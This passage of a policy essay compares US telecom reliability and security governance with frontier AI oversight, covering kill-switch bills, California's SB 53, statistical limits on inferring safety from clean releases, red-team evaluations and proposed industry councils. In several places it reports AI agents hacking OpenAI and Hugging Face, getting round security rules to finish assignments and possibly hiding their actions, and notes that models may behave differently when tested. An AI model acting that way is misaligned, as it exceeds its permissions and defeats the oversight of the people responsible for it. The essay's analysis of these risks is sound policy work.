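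Incidents became a much more important reason for legislation in 2026. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill to a hack by an OpenAI model. In September, Schiff cited expert warnings and developers' loss of control over AI agents (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors gave similar reasons (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own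 rules while their models hacked other companies, and said that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

Companies also wanted a single national rule. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic's head of policy praised SB 53 when Newsom signed it, but said federal standards were essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Some early federal proposals would have given companies what they wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The original FRONTIER Act of July, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), also aimed to replace the patchwork with uniform standards.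 By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

California and New York created much of the patchwork of state laws, which gave companies more reason to ask Congress for a single rule. The wish for one rule therefore explains some companies' support for federal legislation better than it explains why the states acted.

In the telecom cases, the FCC adopted a rule only after a visible failure and an investigation that connected the failure to voluntary practices. California moved from voluntary frameworks to a law without a disaster in between. Newsom had wanted the state to act before people died, and it did. But it had nothing like the FCC's inquiry into the 2012 storm, which had shown officials which practices needed attention. Without such evidence, legislators would have struggled to defend a particular test or security measure as a minimum, and it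 was easier to require companies to disclose and follow their own tests and measures.

The federal bills of 2026 look more like the telecom pattern because they followed actual incidents, but their remedies still match those incidents only loosely. A shutdown switch is useful only if the developer knows that something has gone wrong, and OpenAI learned of one attack by its agents several weeks later, from the victim. Faster detection would have helped more in that case.

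### Do binding promises become weaker promises?

If a company must keep every promise in its framework, it has a reason to put fewer promises there. SB 53 is especially open to this objection because it penalizes developers for breaking promises they write themselves. A careful developer that commits to a difficult test and misses it could pay a fine, while a competitor that promised only to "consider" testing would have done nothing wrong.

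Anthropic made the opposite argument in its letter supporting SB 53, which the committee quoted. It warned that without the law, competition might push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A legal requirement would stop a developer from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. This argument is persuasive for disclosure, since every large developer must cover the same subjects, but much less so for safeguards, because the law does not require them to be equally strict across developers.

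Changes to company frameworks give each side some support. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which fits the objection. But the law was not among the main reasons Anthropic gave, and OpenAI had loosened its own framework for competitive reasons in April 2025, before the law existed. Anthropic also strengthened its policy on outside reviews in April 2026, so developers covered by the law do sometimes promise more. A handful of revisions at two companies is too little evidence to separate the law's effect from other influences.

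In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. With two documents, a company can put its legally binding promises in one and its more ambitious goals in the other, which it can change without breaching the first. This partly answers the objection because companies can still set ambitious goals, but states may be unable to enforce their boldest promises.

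The fine is probably too small to change much. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2%, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The embarrassment of a public finding would matter more, and Illinois's audits might too. An auditor can check whether a company commissioned a particular test before release, but can hardly fail a company that promised to "consider" one. From 2028, a developer that wants a clean audit will have a reason to write vague promises, unless the auditors also report how little those promises require.

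A minimum standard set outside the company would limit this effect. A telephone carrier cannot reduce its 911 duties by lowering its own goals, and a signatory of the EU code cannot rewrite the code to match a weaker framework. Companies would still have a reason to press for a low minimum, but they would have to do so while officials were drafting it, when other people could argue against them.

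## Does the comparison survive when failures are rare, new or hidden?

The comparison holds up well for AI failures that resemble outages, such as lost service and many of the mistakes made by AI agents. It is much weaker for misuse, loss of control and slow harm to society, which people may not notice in time or be able to undo. Telecom also has trouble with hidden failures. Hackers backed by the Chinese government spied on US phone networks for years without causing an outage, so the methods that carriers and the FCC use to learn from outages were of little help.

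### Why outages are easy to learn from

Phone service mostly either works or doesn't, so customers and carriers notice a failure quickly. Outages are also frequent, and carriers restore service after each one, though people can die when an outage delays an ambulance. Engineers can usually work out what went wrong, and they broadly agree on remedies such as generators and separate cable routes.

Together, these properties let a carrier learn by trial and error. It can install a generator, wait for the next power cut and see whether the phones stay on. ATIS's rule that a practice should be proven through actual use depends on such trials occurring.

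Tracing a cause is difficult, though. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on the reliability engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, warns against what the researcher David Woods calls the component substitution fallacy, the idea that the way to make a system reliable is to find and fix its defective parts. One of its examples is a failure at Microsoft's Azure cloud service in July 2026 that lasted about five hours. Microsoft had planned to repair one optical device, but a software defect extended the work to every such device connecting a data centre to the outside world. A safety check approved the work because it assessed each device separately. The post lists seven contributors to the failure. The 2024 AT&T outage also had several contributing causes.

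Investigators could still reconstruct both failures and recommend specific repairs, which is enough for a council to write a useful practice.

### Which AI harms behave like outages

| Harm | Would people notice? | Is it frequent and recoverable? | Could investigators find the cause? | Do experts agree on remedies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | Yes, quickly | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
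| Agent errors | Often, but sometimes months later | Usually | They can often see what the agent did, less often why | Partly |
| Misuse | Perhaps only after an attack | The worst cases would be rare and might be irreversible | With difficulty | Partly |
| Loss of control | Uncertain | Mild cases have happened; a severe one might be irreversible | Uncertain | No |
| Slow social harm | Gradually, if at all | It has no separate events to count, and recovery could take years | With great difficulty | No |

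AI outages fit the telecom model almost perfectly. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of complaints. Four leading services had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

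Those figures probably overstate the decline in reliability. They count complaints rather than lost time, and a fast-growing service can pass ten times its median partly because it has more users. Lost user-minutes would be a better measure, and developers could calculate them from their own records. Telephone engineers would also recognize the remedies, since many of the failures began in the cloud services that AI companies rent. One fault at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 produced more than 315,000 complaints in the US.

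Agent errors fit the comparison less well. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or filling in forms, and its developer can usually keep a log of what it did. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the owner will probably notice and may have a backup. But an engineer can test a misconfigured switch in a laboratory and expect it to fail the same way again, whereas an agent may do something different each time. Noam's *Into the next generation of digital protection* describes AI as often a "black box" that reaches its conclusions very fast and in ways that are hard to reconstruct. A developer may therefore know which website an agent broke into without knowing why.

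When someone misuses a model, the developer can see the conversation but not the harm, which happens elsewhere. Suppose a hundred people ask a model detailed questions about a dangerous virus, and 99 of them are students and researchers. If the hundredth spends a year preparing an attack, the developer has no failure to study during that year. Even after the attack, investigators might struggle to separate the model's contribution from what the attacker learned from books, colleagues or a competitor's model. The developer could refuse more questions, but that would also burden the students and researchers.

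A telephone company can learn from its worst outage because the network and the company survive it. An AI developer might not get that chance after a severe loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's intentions and they cannot stop it. There is also no settled list of safeguards for a council to adopt in advance, which is why Anthropic's first framework left its highest safety levels largely undefined.

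Slow social harm is the least like an outage. If people gradually lose skills because they rely on AI, nobody can say when the failure started or how many users it affected. Schools, phones and the economy change over the same years, so researchers would have to rule those out as explanations. They would also struggle to find a comparison group of people who do not use AI.

### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

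For the worst harms, a good record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that developers have released 20 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carries the same risk *p*, the chance of 20 safe releases in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 20 times. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of *p* that would give such a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05

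*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A record of 20 clean releases is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 14% per release, though the true risk could be close to zero.

| True risk per release | Chance of 20 clean releases | Clean releases needed to rule out a risk this high |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

If each release carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, developers would have a better than one-in-three chance of making 20 releases without one, and about a 64% chance of at least one in the next 20. To show from the record alone that the risk is below 1%, they would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe.

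Even the 14% limit depends on generous assumptions. The calculation treats the releases as independent, but a developer often builds one model with the methods it used for the last, so a flaw that is harmless in one may be present in all of them. It also assumes that the risk stays the same, although developers are trying to make each model more capable than the one before. If only the last five releases are similar enough to the next one to be included, the limit rises to 45%. If only the latest release is, the limit is 95%, which is too high to be informative.

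The calculation also assumes that people would have noticed a catastrophe by now. They would notice a pandemic, but perhaps not a theft of model weights that leads to an attack two years later. If there were only a 50% chance that they would have noticed, the limit would double to about 28%.

Most people who follow AI would put the risk of past releases far below 14%, and they can have good reasons, such as tests showing that a model was not capable enough to help with a biological weapon. But the clean record adds little to that evidence. Noam makes a related argument that when AI systems control other systems, the risk of failure that remains after a company takes precautions is so hard to quantify that nobody will insure it.

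Telecom rarely has this problem, because carriers usually have enough outages to analyse. If a carrier's outages fall from 100 one year to 70 the next, and the outages are independent of one another, luck alone would produce a change that large only about one time in 50. The carrier might still have changed how it counts outages.

### The advice on signalling security

Telecom has failures that nobody counts. Phone networks exchange messages to set up calls, deliver texts and serve roaming customers. Two of the systems they use, Signaling System 7 (SS7) and Diameter, have weaknesses that outsiders have used to track people's locations. The victim's phone keeps working, so the carrier has no outage to report.

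The councils identified the problem early. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024) gives most of the history:

- **March 2017:** CSRIC recommended that carriers monitor and filter SS7 traffic, assess their security and share information about threats. That August the FCC urged carriers to follow the advice.
- **March 2018:** CSRIC made similar recommendations for Diameter. In April the FCC asked for comment on progress with SS7, and the largest carriers said they had adopted the measures relevant to their networks.
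- **February 2020:** the FCC asked about Diameter and got much the same answer.
- **March 2024:** after a letter from Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, the FCC asked about both systems again, this time about location tracking in particular.

The record suggests that carriers acted on the advice. In the FCC's *Chairman Pai Announces Industry Progress in Addressing Diameter Network Security Issue* (2020), the head of the responsible bureau said that staff had contacted wireless companies and "found widespread adoption across the industry", with most having put the measures in place or begun to. In July 2024, the FCC told lawmakers that carriers nationwide had implemented its best practices, according to *FCC Says Call Routing Protocols Need Better Security* (Foretek, 2024).

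The attacks apparently continued despite the advice. Kevin Briggs, a telecom specialist at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told the FCC in 2024 of successful attempts since then to track people through US networks. He also described apparently reliable information about the monitoring of calls and texts. CISA said Briggs had not written in an official capacity, according to IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024). Verizon and T-Mobile told the FCC they knew of no such incidents since 2018. AT&T said it had shared confidential information about known threats.

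These statements can all be true, because a carrier that fails to detect an attack will honestly report that it knows of none. The carriers may also have adopted only part of the advice. In 2017 the FCC's CSRIC had told them to apply new defences cautiously, since nearly all SS7 traffic is legitimate. Or they may have followed the advice fully but the advice was too weak, or attackers may have got in through smaller companies. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the FCC had no independent evidence to choose between them.

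An audit might have provided some evidence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, called for mandatory reports and audits. EPIC's *Reply Comment* (2024) quotes T-Mobile as objecting that carriers should not have to show the FCC their security audits. The wireless trade association CTIA argued that an audit requirement would add to an existing patchwork of rules. That is a reasonable complaint about regulatory burden, but it doesn't help the FCC find out whether the defences work.

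The government also withheld evidence of its own. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. The report was unclassified, but CISA refused to publish it for four years. EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit and released it on 19 November 2026. Millions of customers would have noticed an outage the same day if it had been as widespread as the spying the report suggested was possible.

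### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into several US communications companies. The FCC counts at least eight and Gallagher at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers obtained records of whom customers had called, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly concentrated on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

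Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not use the SS7 weaknesses to get into the networks, although one said they used SS7 for some early reconnaissance. So the case is poor evidence that the councils' signalling advice would have kept them out. Wyden argues that if CISA had published its report in 2022, Congress could have required security standards in time to prevent the hacks. That is possible, but the hackers had access for years before the disclosure, and Congress still had not passed such standards two years afterward.

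Outage reports could not have revealed the intrusion, because they measure lost user-minutes and a hacker can copy a million customers' call records without interrupting their service. Once discovered, the case was quite easy to learn from, since engineers already knew the remedies and the carriers had not applied them consistently. According to the FCC, the hackers exploited publicly known weaknesses that carriers could have avoided. Biden administration officials said that ordinary precautions, such as installing security updates and protecting administrators' accounts, would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier" for China.

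### The rule that lasted ten months

On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, the FCC ruled that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 wiretapping law, already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. Under that ruling, a carrier that failed to change default passwords or repair known weaknesses would probably be breaking the law. The FCC also proposed that a wide range of communications companies adopt plans for managing cyber risks and certify each year that they had done so. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said "We do not have the luxury of waiting" (Telecompetitor 2024, in a later update).

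Three trade associations asked the FCC to reverse the ruling, and in October 2025 they set out what carriers were doing voluntarily. On 20 November the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives several reasons:

- **Scope:** the relevant section of CALEA covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", but the ruling had applied it to entire networks.
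- **Authority:** the FCC can enforce its reading of CALEA only after making rules, and it had made none on this point.
- **Process:** it had adopted the ruling without public notice or comment.
- **Usefulness:** the ruling put the same vague duty on every carrier and didn't tell them which weaknesses to repair first.
- **Voluntary progress:** carriers had agreed to install updates faster, review who had access to their systems, search harder for intruders and share more information.

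The trade associations said in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that the FCC's decision preserved the agility they needed to respond to complex threats.

Anna Gomez, the Democratic commissioner, dissented. She argued that CALEA does require carriers to secure their networks, and that "Handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers working for a foreign state. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she objected that the FCC had set no objectives or milestones for the voluntary approach, so the public could not tell whether it had succeeded. The majority declined her proposal for a bipartisan rulemaking to improve the requirements.

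The majority had a good case against the ruling as written. Courts might well have rejected a broad duty that the FCC had drawn from a wiretapping law without asking for comments, and the 2007 backup-power rule had shown how a hurried rule can fail. These objections do not explain why the FCC also withdrew the proposal. Taking comments on the proposal would have resolved the complaint about process, and the FCC could have narrowed it to cover fewer companies or more specific weaknesses.

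The evidence for voluntary progress was also thin. It came largely from the trade associations, which said that "some" carriers had taken additional steps, and that carriers had acted "where practical". The FCC called the result a significant change from January, but cited no inspection or adoption figures. The industry had offered similar assurances in its 2015 plan for confidential meetings, and Salt Typhoon still got in. Carriers may have become more secure in 2025, since the hack had embarrassed them and they had new information about how it was done, but nobody outside the government and the companies can tell.

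In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed another voluntary arrangement. Their bill would set up a working group to write security practices for telecom companies, review them every two years and update them after major incidents. CSRIC already does much of this, so the more useful addition is an optional certificate from an independent assessor, which would at least let customers identify companies that had let an outsider check their security.

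The closest AI equivalent to Salt Typhoon would be a theft of model weights. The developer's service would keep working, so its customers would notice nothing. Telecom's record suggests that a voluntary system could miss such a theft for years, even if every company had access to good advice on preventing it.

### Near misses

People who think the telecom comparison still works can point to substitutes for observed catastrophes, the most familiar being near misses. An agent that gets past a password and then stops has done no lasting harm, but its developer can study which control failed, much as a carrier studies a small outage.

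Near misses are good for finding causes but much less useful for estimating risk. Suppose an industry has 20 near misses a year for ten years and no catastrophe. Applying the calculation used for model releases to those 200 near misses gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the share that turn into catastrophes. At 20 near misses a year, the yearly risk of a catastrophe could then be as high as 26%. Counting only the ten years without a catastrophe gives the same 26%. A more precise estimate would require knowing the share of near misses that end in catastrophe, and a record without catastrophes gives only an upper limit for it.

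A trend in near misses can be more informative. If near misses fall by half, the risk of catastrophe also falls by half, provided that the remaining near misses are as dangerous as before. Developers cannot assume this, because they might stop agents from making common careless mistakes without changing a rare and more dangerous kind of behaviour.

Near misses also help only with harms that develop through stages the developer can see. A loss of control could well begin with small, unauthorised actions that appear in a company's logs. Misuse is harder to catch this way, because a user who asks a dangerous question and then gives up may look exactly like one who got what they needed.

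### Evaluations and deliberate tests

A developer can test a model before any misuse happens by paying experts to try to get dangerous help from it, and it can make far more of these attempts than releases. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of similar attempts would succeed. This limit is much tighter than any that 20 releases could provide.

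The limit also applies to the success rate of the testers' attempts, which differs from the number of successful attacks in real use. If users made a million similar attempts, a success rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 successes. Real attackers may also try approaches the testers did not think of, and can keep adjusting them until one works. Models may also behave differently when tested. AT&T's laboratory tests before its 2024 outage had a simpler version of the same problem.

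Tests are therefore much better at finding problems than at showing that there are none. If an evaluator gets a model to explain something dangerous, the developer has proof of a weakness and can start fixing it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. A test that finds nothing is most convincing when the model lacks the basic ability, because then it matters less how anyone phrases the request. As models become more capable, developers will be less able to rely on this kind of result and will have to argue instead that their safeguards work.

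For misuse, tests are still the best substitute available. They can show whether a model gives useful help and whether a safeguard blocks it, but not how many people would try to build a weapon or whether they would succeed with that help, because nobody can ethically run the experiment.

### The AI incidents of 2026

A stronger reply is that AI failures have already become visible. In 2026 developers disclosed a series of incidents involving their agents. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described in detail an incident in which its agents caused security problems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Surfing Complexity compares the agents to a colleague who exploits unknown flaws to get round the company's security rules, just to finish an assignment.

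The incidents show that people can observe agent errors, trace them and recover from them. A council could already write practices about what an agent may access during a test, and later incidents would show whether those practices worked. For this kind of failure, the telecom model needs fairly little change.

But the record includes only incidents that somebody found, in some cases months later. An agent that hid its actions well would be less likely to appear in it, so the record may understate how common such behaviour is. Telecom has the same problem. Before September 2024, a public list of known intrusions would have omitted Salt Typhoon, the most serious one.

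Failures may also become harder to trace. Surfing Complexity argues that agents' behaviour will grow more complex as models improve, but no more human-like. It predicts an incident in which AI agents repairing a company's computer systems make a fault worse, and engineers have to understand both the original fault and what the agents have done since. Customers would notice at once, and the incident might well count as an ordinary outage, but the remedy would be far less obvious than installing a spare generator.

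These substitutes are of little use for studying slow social harm. Laboratory tests last only days or weeks, and a gradual loss of skill produces no near misses. Researchers would have to follow groups of people for years, for example by comparing schools that introduced AI at different times. They would need to start before nearly every school had it, to have a comparison group.

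## What would a council for frontier AI need to do differently?

A copy of CSRIC would be more open than any body that now deals with frontier AI, but it would probably be too weak. CSRIC manages without inspectors partly because outages show the FCC where the council's advice has failed, and the worst AI failures may come without such warning. An AI council would therefore need inspectors who can examine companies before anything goes wrong, and a government that can act on what they find. It would also need enough other members to outvote the companies when company and public interests diverge.

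### The bodies that exist

| | CSRIC | Frontier Model Forum | White House task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | The FCC, through a charter and a list of tasks | A board of six, all employees of member companies | The president and the four officials who lead it |
| Who is absent | Mainly small companies and customers with no organisation to represent them | Governments, independent researchers and the public have no board seats | Everyone outside the government |
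| What it publishes | Its reports and a searchable catalogue of practices | Issue briefs and technical reports, but not what members tell each other | Announcements and lists of commitments |

CSRIC's openness comes mostly from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The act requires balanced membership, public meetings, and advance notice of each meeting, normally at least 15 days. A government employee called the designated federal officer approves each agenda and can adjourn a meeting. An archived FCC page names CSRIC's officer and a deputy.

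These rules cover only part of the telecom system. Working groups can meet in private, and the law does not apply to ATIS, the private body that maintains the best-practice database. All the co-chairs ATIS lists for its reliability committee and that committee's three active subcommittees work for carriers. The committee meets the FCC in public every quarter, but carriers have more control over the database's upkeep than over the council.

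To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. A university or a consumer group could hardly meet the first requirement. When the founders announced the Forum in 2023, they said it would set up an advisory board over the coming months, ITBusiness.ca reported. The Forum's annual report for 2024–25 names its directors but no advisory board. It describes working groups that met every two months and included outside biosafety experts. Those experts can influence a draft but have no say in whether the Forum publishes it.

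Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the task force's working group on the Accord, according to Stan. The advisory-committee law exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees, so it probably does not apply to the task force. The officials can meet the six signatories without inviting anyone else.

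The task force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter in October 2026, whereas a CSRIC charter usually lasts two years. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models. The science advisers' council is a public advisory committee, so outsiders may see more of its work than of the task force's.

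### The planned standards authority

The nearest thing to a new council is an industry project. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A Chinese summary of that reporting, 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives four planned functions:

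- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

This would make the authority much more like a standing council than the Forum is. But the planners had not settled its membership rules or whether it would run tests itself. They did not expect the authority to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models at first, and some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to entry for those developers.

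The three companies first wanted to build something with the government. In July 2026 the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). 李 reports that this effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves.

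*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that both plans are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. Most brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA by law, a federal commission approves its rules, and it can fine members or bar them from the business. Without such powers, the industry's AI authority could not make even its founding companies follow its standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may yet give the industry permission to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Permission would add legitimacy, but it would not oblige anyone to join or obey.

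### Agreements between competitors

Any council of AI developers brings rivals together to agree on how they will behave, and competition law polices such agreements. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most joint technical standards.

Much of a safety council's work carries fairly little antitrust risk. For example, recommending that developers report stolen model weights within three days restricts nobody's sales. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A joint promise to delay new models is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Safety is a poor defence for that kind of agreement. In *National Society of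 Professional Engineers* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that they could not justify the ban by saying that competition itself was harmful.

Telecom's arrangement lowers the risk because CSRIC gives advice to a government agency at public meetings, carriers can decline the advice, and the drafting rules keep commercial products out of it. The Forum relies more on limiting the subject matter. Its 2025 agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, none of which includes prices or release dates.

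*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The paper is right to distrust a broad exemption, because a few leading developers could use one to set terms for everyone else. But developers who sincerely wanted to slow down together would still face legal risk, even with the Federal Trade Commission's chairman helping to lead the task force, because the Justice Department, the states and private companies can also sue.

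The Defense Production Act already provides a narrower tool. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. It is uncertain whether the act's defence purposes would extend to a pause in AI development, but its safeguards are a good model. Officials supervise the agreement, and the protection covers only what they have approved.

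An AI council could also use a 2004 law that limits antitrust damages for standards bodies. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of its participants, provide due process and appeals, and work by consensus. The Forum would have trouble qualifying because it is a members' organisation. The law also protects only the body, not the companies that take part.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

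The telecom industry mostly publishes remedies without disclosing specific weaknesses. Anyone can read that carriers should put 911 circuits on separate routes, but a carrier's report on which circuits failed stays confidential. This works because the remedies are familiar and reveal little. In AI, a detailed explanation of how to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards may also show how to bypass them.

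The Forum has proposed three tiers for information from biological safety tests: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept within the company. For example, a developer might announce that a model had crossed a threshold, show outside virologists how it ran the test, and keep the questions and answers private. The weakness is that each developer sorts its own results, and it can be hard to tell whether a finding is dangerous to release or only embarrassing.

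Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose a similar division for a national body: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of what a model can do. They want these tiers in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to extend secrecy when nobody has defined its limits. They also warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. That warning deserves some weight because Nguyen used to be the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency.

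An AI council should probably let someone outside the company decide which tier a finding belongs in, and it should set a date for reconsidering each decision to keep a finding secret. The government kept the 2022 report on weaknesses in US phone networks from the public for four years. If a review had been required after, say, six months, an official would have had to defend that choice while carriers could still have acted on the report.

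### Chemicals and nuclear power

A City Journal article calls self-regulation the most likely path to sensible AI measures. Two well-known studies of older industries suggest that whether self-regulation works depends on what happens to a company that fails to comply.

The US chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to commit to codes containing 106 management practices. They reported their own progress to the association, which had no outside inspectors and did not expel members for falling behind.

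In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed more than 3,000 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. For each one, they weighted toxic releases by how harmful the chemicals were and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry. They found no evidence that the programme had made members improve faster, and members had improved more slowly than non-members.

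The companies chose whether to join, so members might have done even worse without the programme. King and Lenox measured emissions, not the risk of an accident like Bhopal. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing a code is enough. One likely explanation is that weak performers joined because membership improved their reputation whether or not they changed.

King and Lenox could do this only because a separate law required plants to publish their toxic releases by name. Nobody could run the same study on the telecom councils, because the public can't see company-level results from outage reports or adoption surveys. The chemical association later required its members to get certified by independent auditors.

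Nuclear power companies had more success. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees describes its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sent teams, which included engineers on loan from other companies, to watch a plant's staff at work and read its records. It then rated the plant but kept the rating from the public. The chief executives met every year and learned how each plant had done, so those whose plants had done poorly had to face the others.

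Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees's account suggests that executives heeded INPO's advice partly because they knew the regulator backed it.

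It also helped that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, hence Rees's title, and that the industry's own insurer required INPO membership. Reliability improved greatly in the 1980s, but the regulator was also tightening its rules. Because every US nuclear operator belonged to INPO, Rees had no comparison group to separate INPO's effect from that of the rules. His book is therefore better evidence of how inspection changed behaviour than of how much safety it added.

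To some extent, an incident at one AI developer also affects the others. After Anthropic's visa incident, the task force demanded reports from every AI company. But nuclear companies of that period mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by showing each other their control rooms, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers. An AI version of INPO could use its methods but would need independent inspectors instead of engineers on loan from rivals.

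### Independent seats and votes

Under a consensus rule, any company can block a practice it dislikes. Giving outsiders votes could change that without letting them impose unworkable practices.

Suppose a council has 15 members, six from developers and nine from outside the industry, and adopts practices by a two-thirds vote, or ten votes. The nine outsiders could pass a practice with one developer's support, but the six developers could block it if they all opposed it. At least one company that would have to follow the practice would therefore have to think it feasible. The council could publish the other developers' objections.

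Several proposals include seats for outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve some for allied governments and public interest groups. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want AI rules to include representation from civil society. Public governors already outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. These arrangements don't guarantee independence. Nguyen and colleagues describe "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change and the board slowly loses sight of the public's priorities. The danger is greater in AI than in most fields because most AI experts have worked for a developer, taken its money or hoped for a job there. Fixed terms and a ban on taking industry jobs for a year or two afterwards would help, though they would also put off some good candidates.

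Paying nine outsiders $200,000 each would cost $1.8 million a year, equal to 60% of the Forum's operating revenue in 2025. Nguyen and colleagues argue that industry money should not pay for writing the standards, though companies could fund shared testing tools. Some neutral money exists, since philanthropies have already contributed to the Forum's $12 million AI Safety Fund, which pays for research. But a council that depended on such money would need funding that lasts longer than a grant.

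The best objection to outside votes is that companies could refuse to join, as Meta refused to sign the EU code. Outside votes are therefore most useful where staying out puts companies at a disadvantage, as it does in Europe, where the AI Act's duties apply whether or not they sign the code.

### Inspectors with somewhere to send their findings

Inspection addresses the problem that AT&T's outage exposed, in which employees skipped a good written procedure. An inspector could choose several of an AI developer's recent model releases, list the tests the developer promised for each, and ask for the dated results and the name of whoever approved the release.

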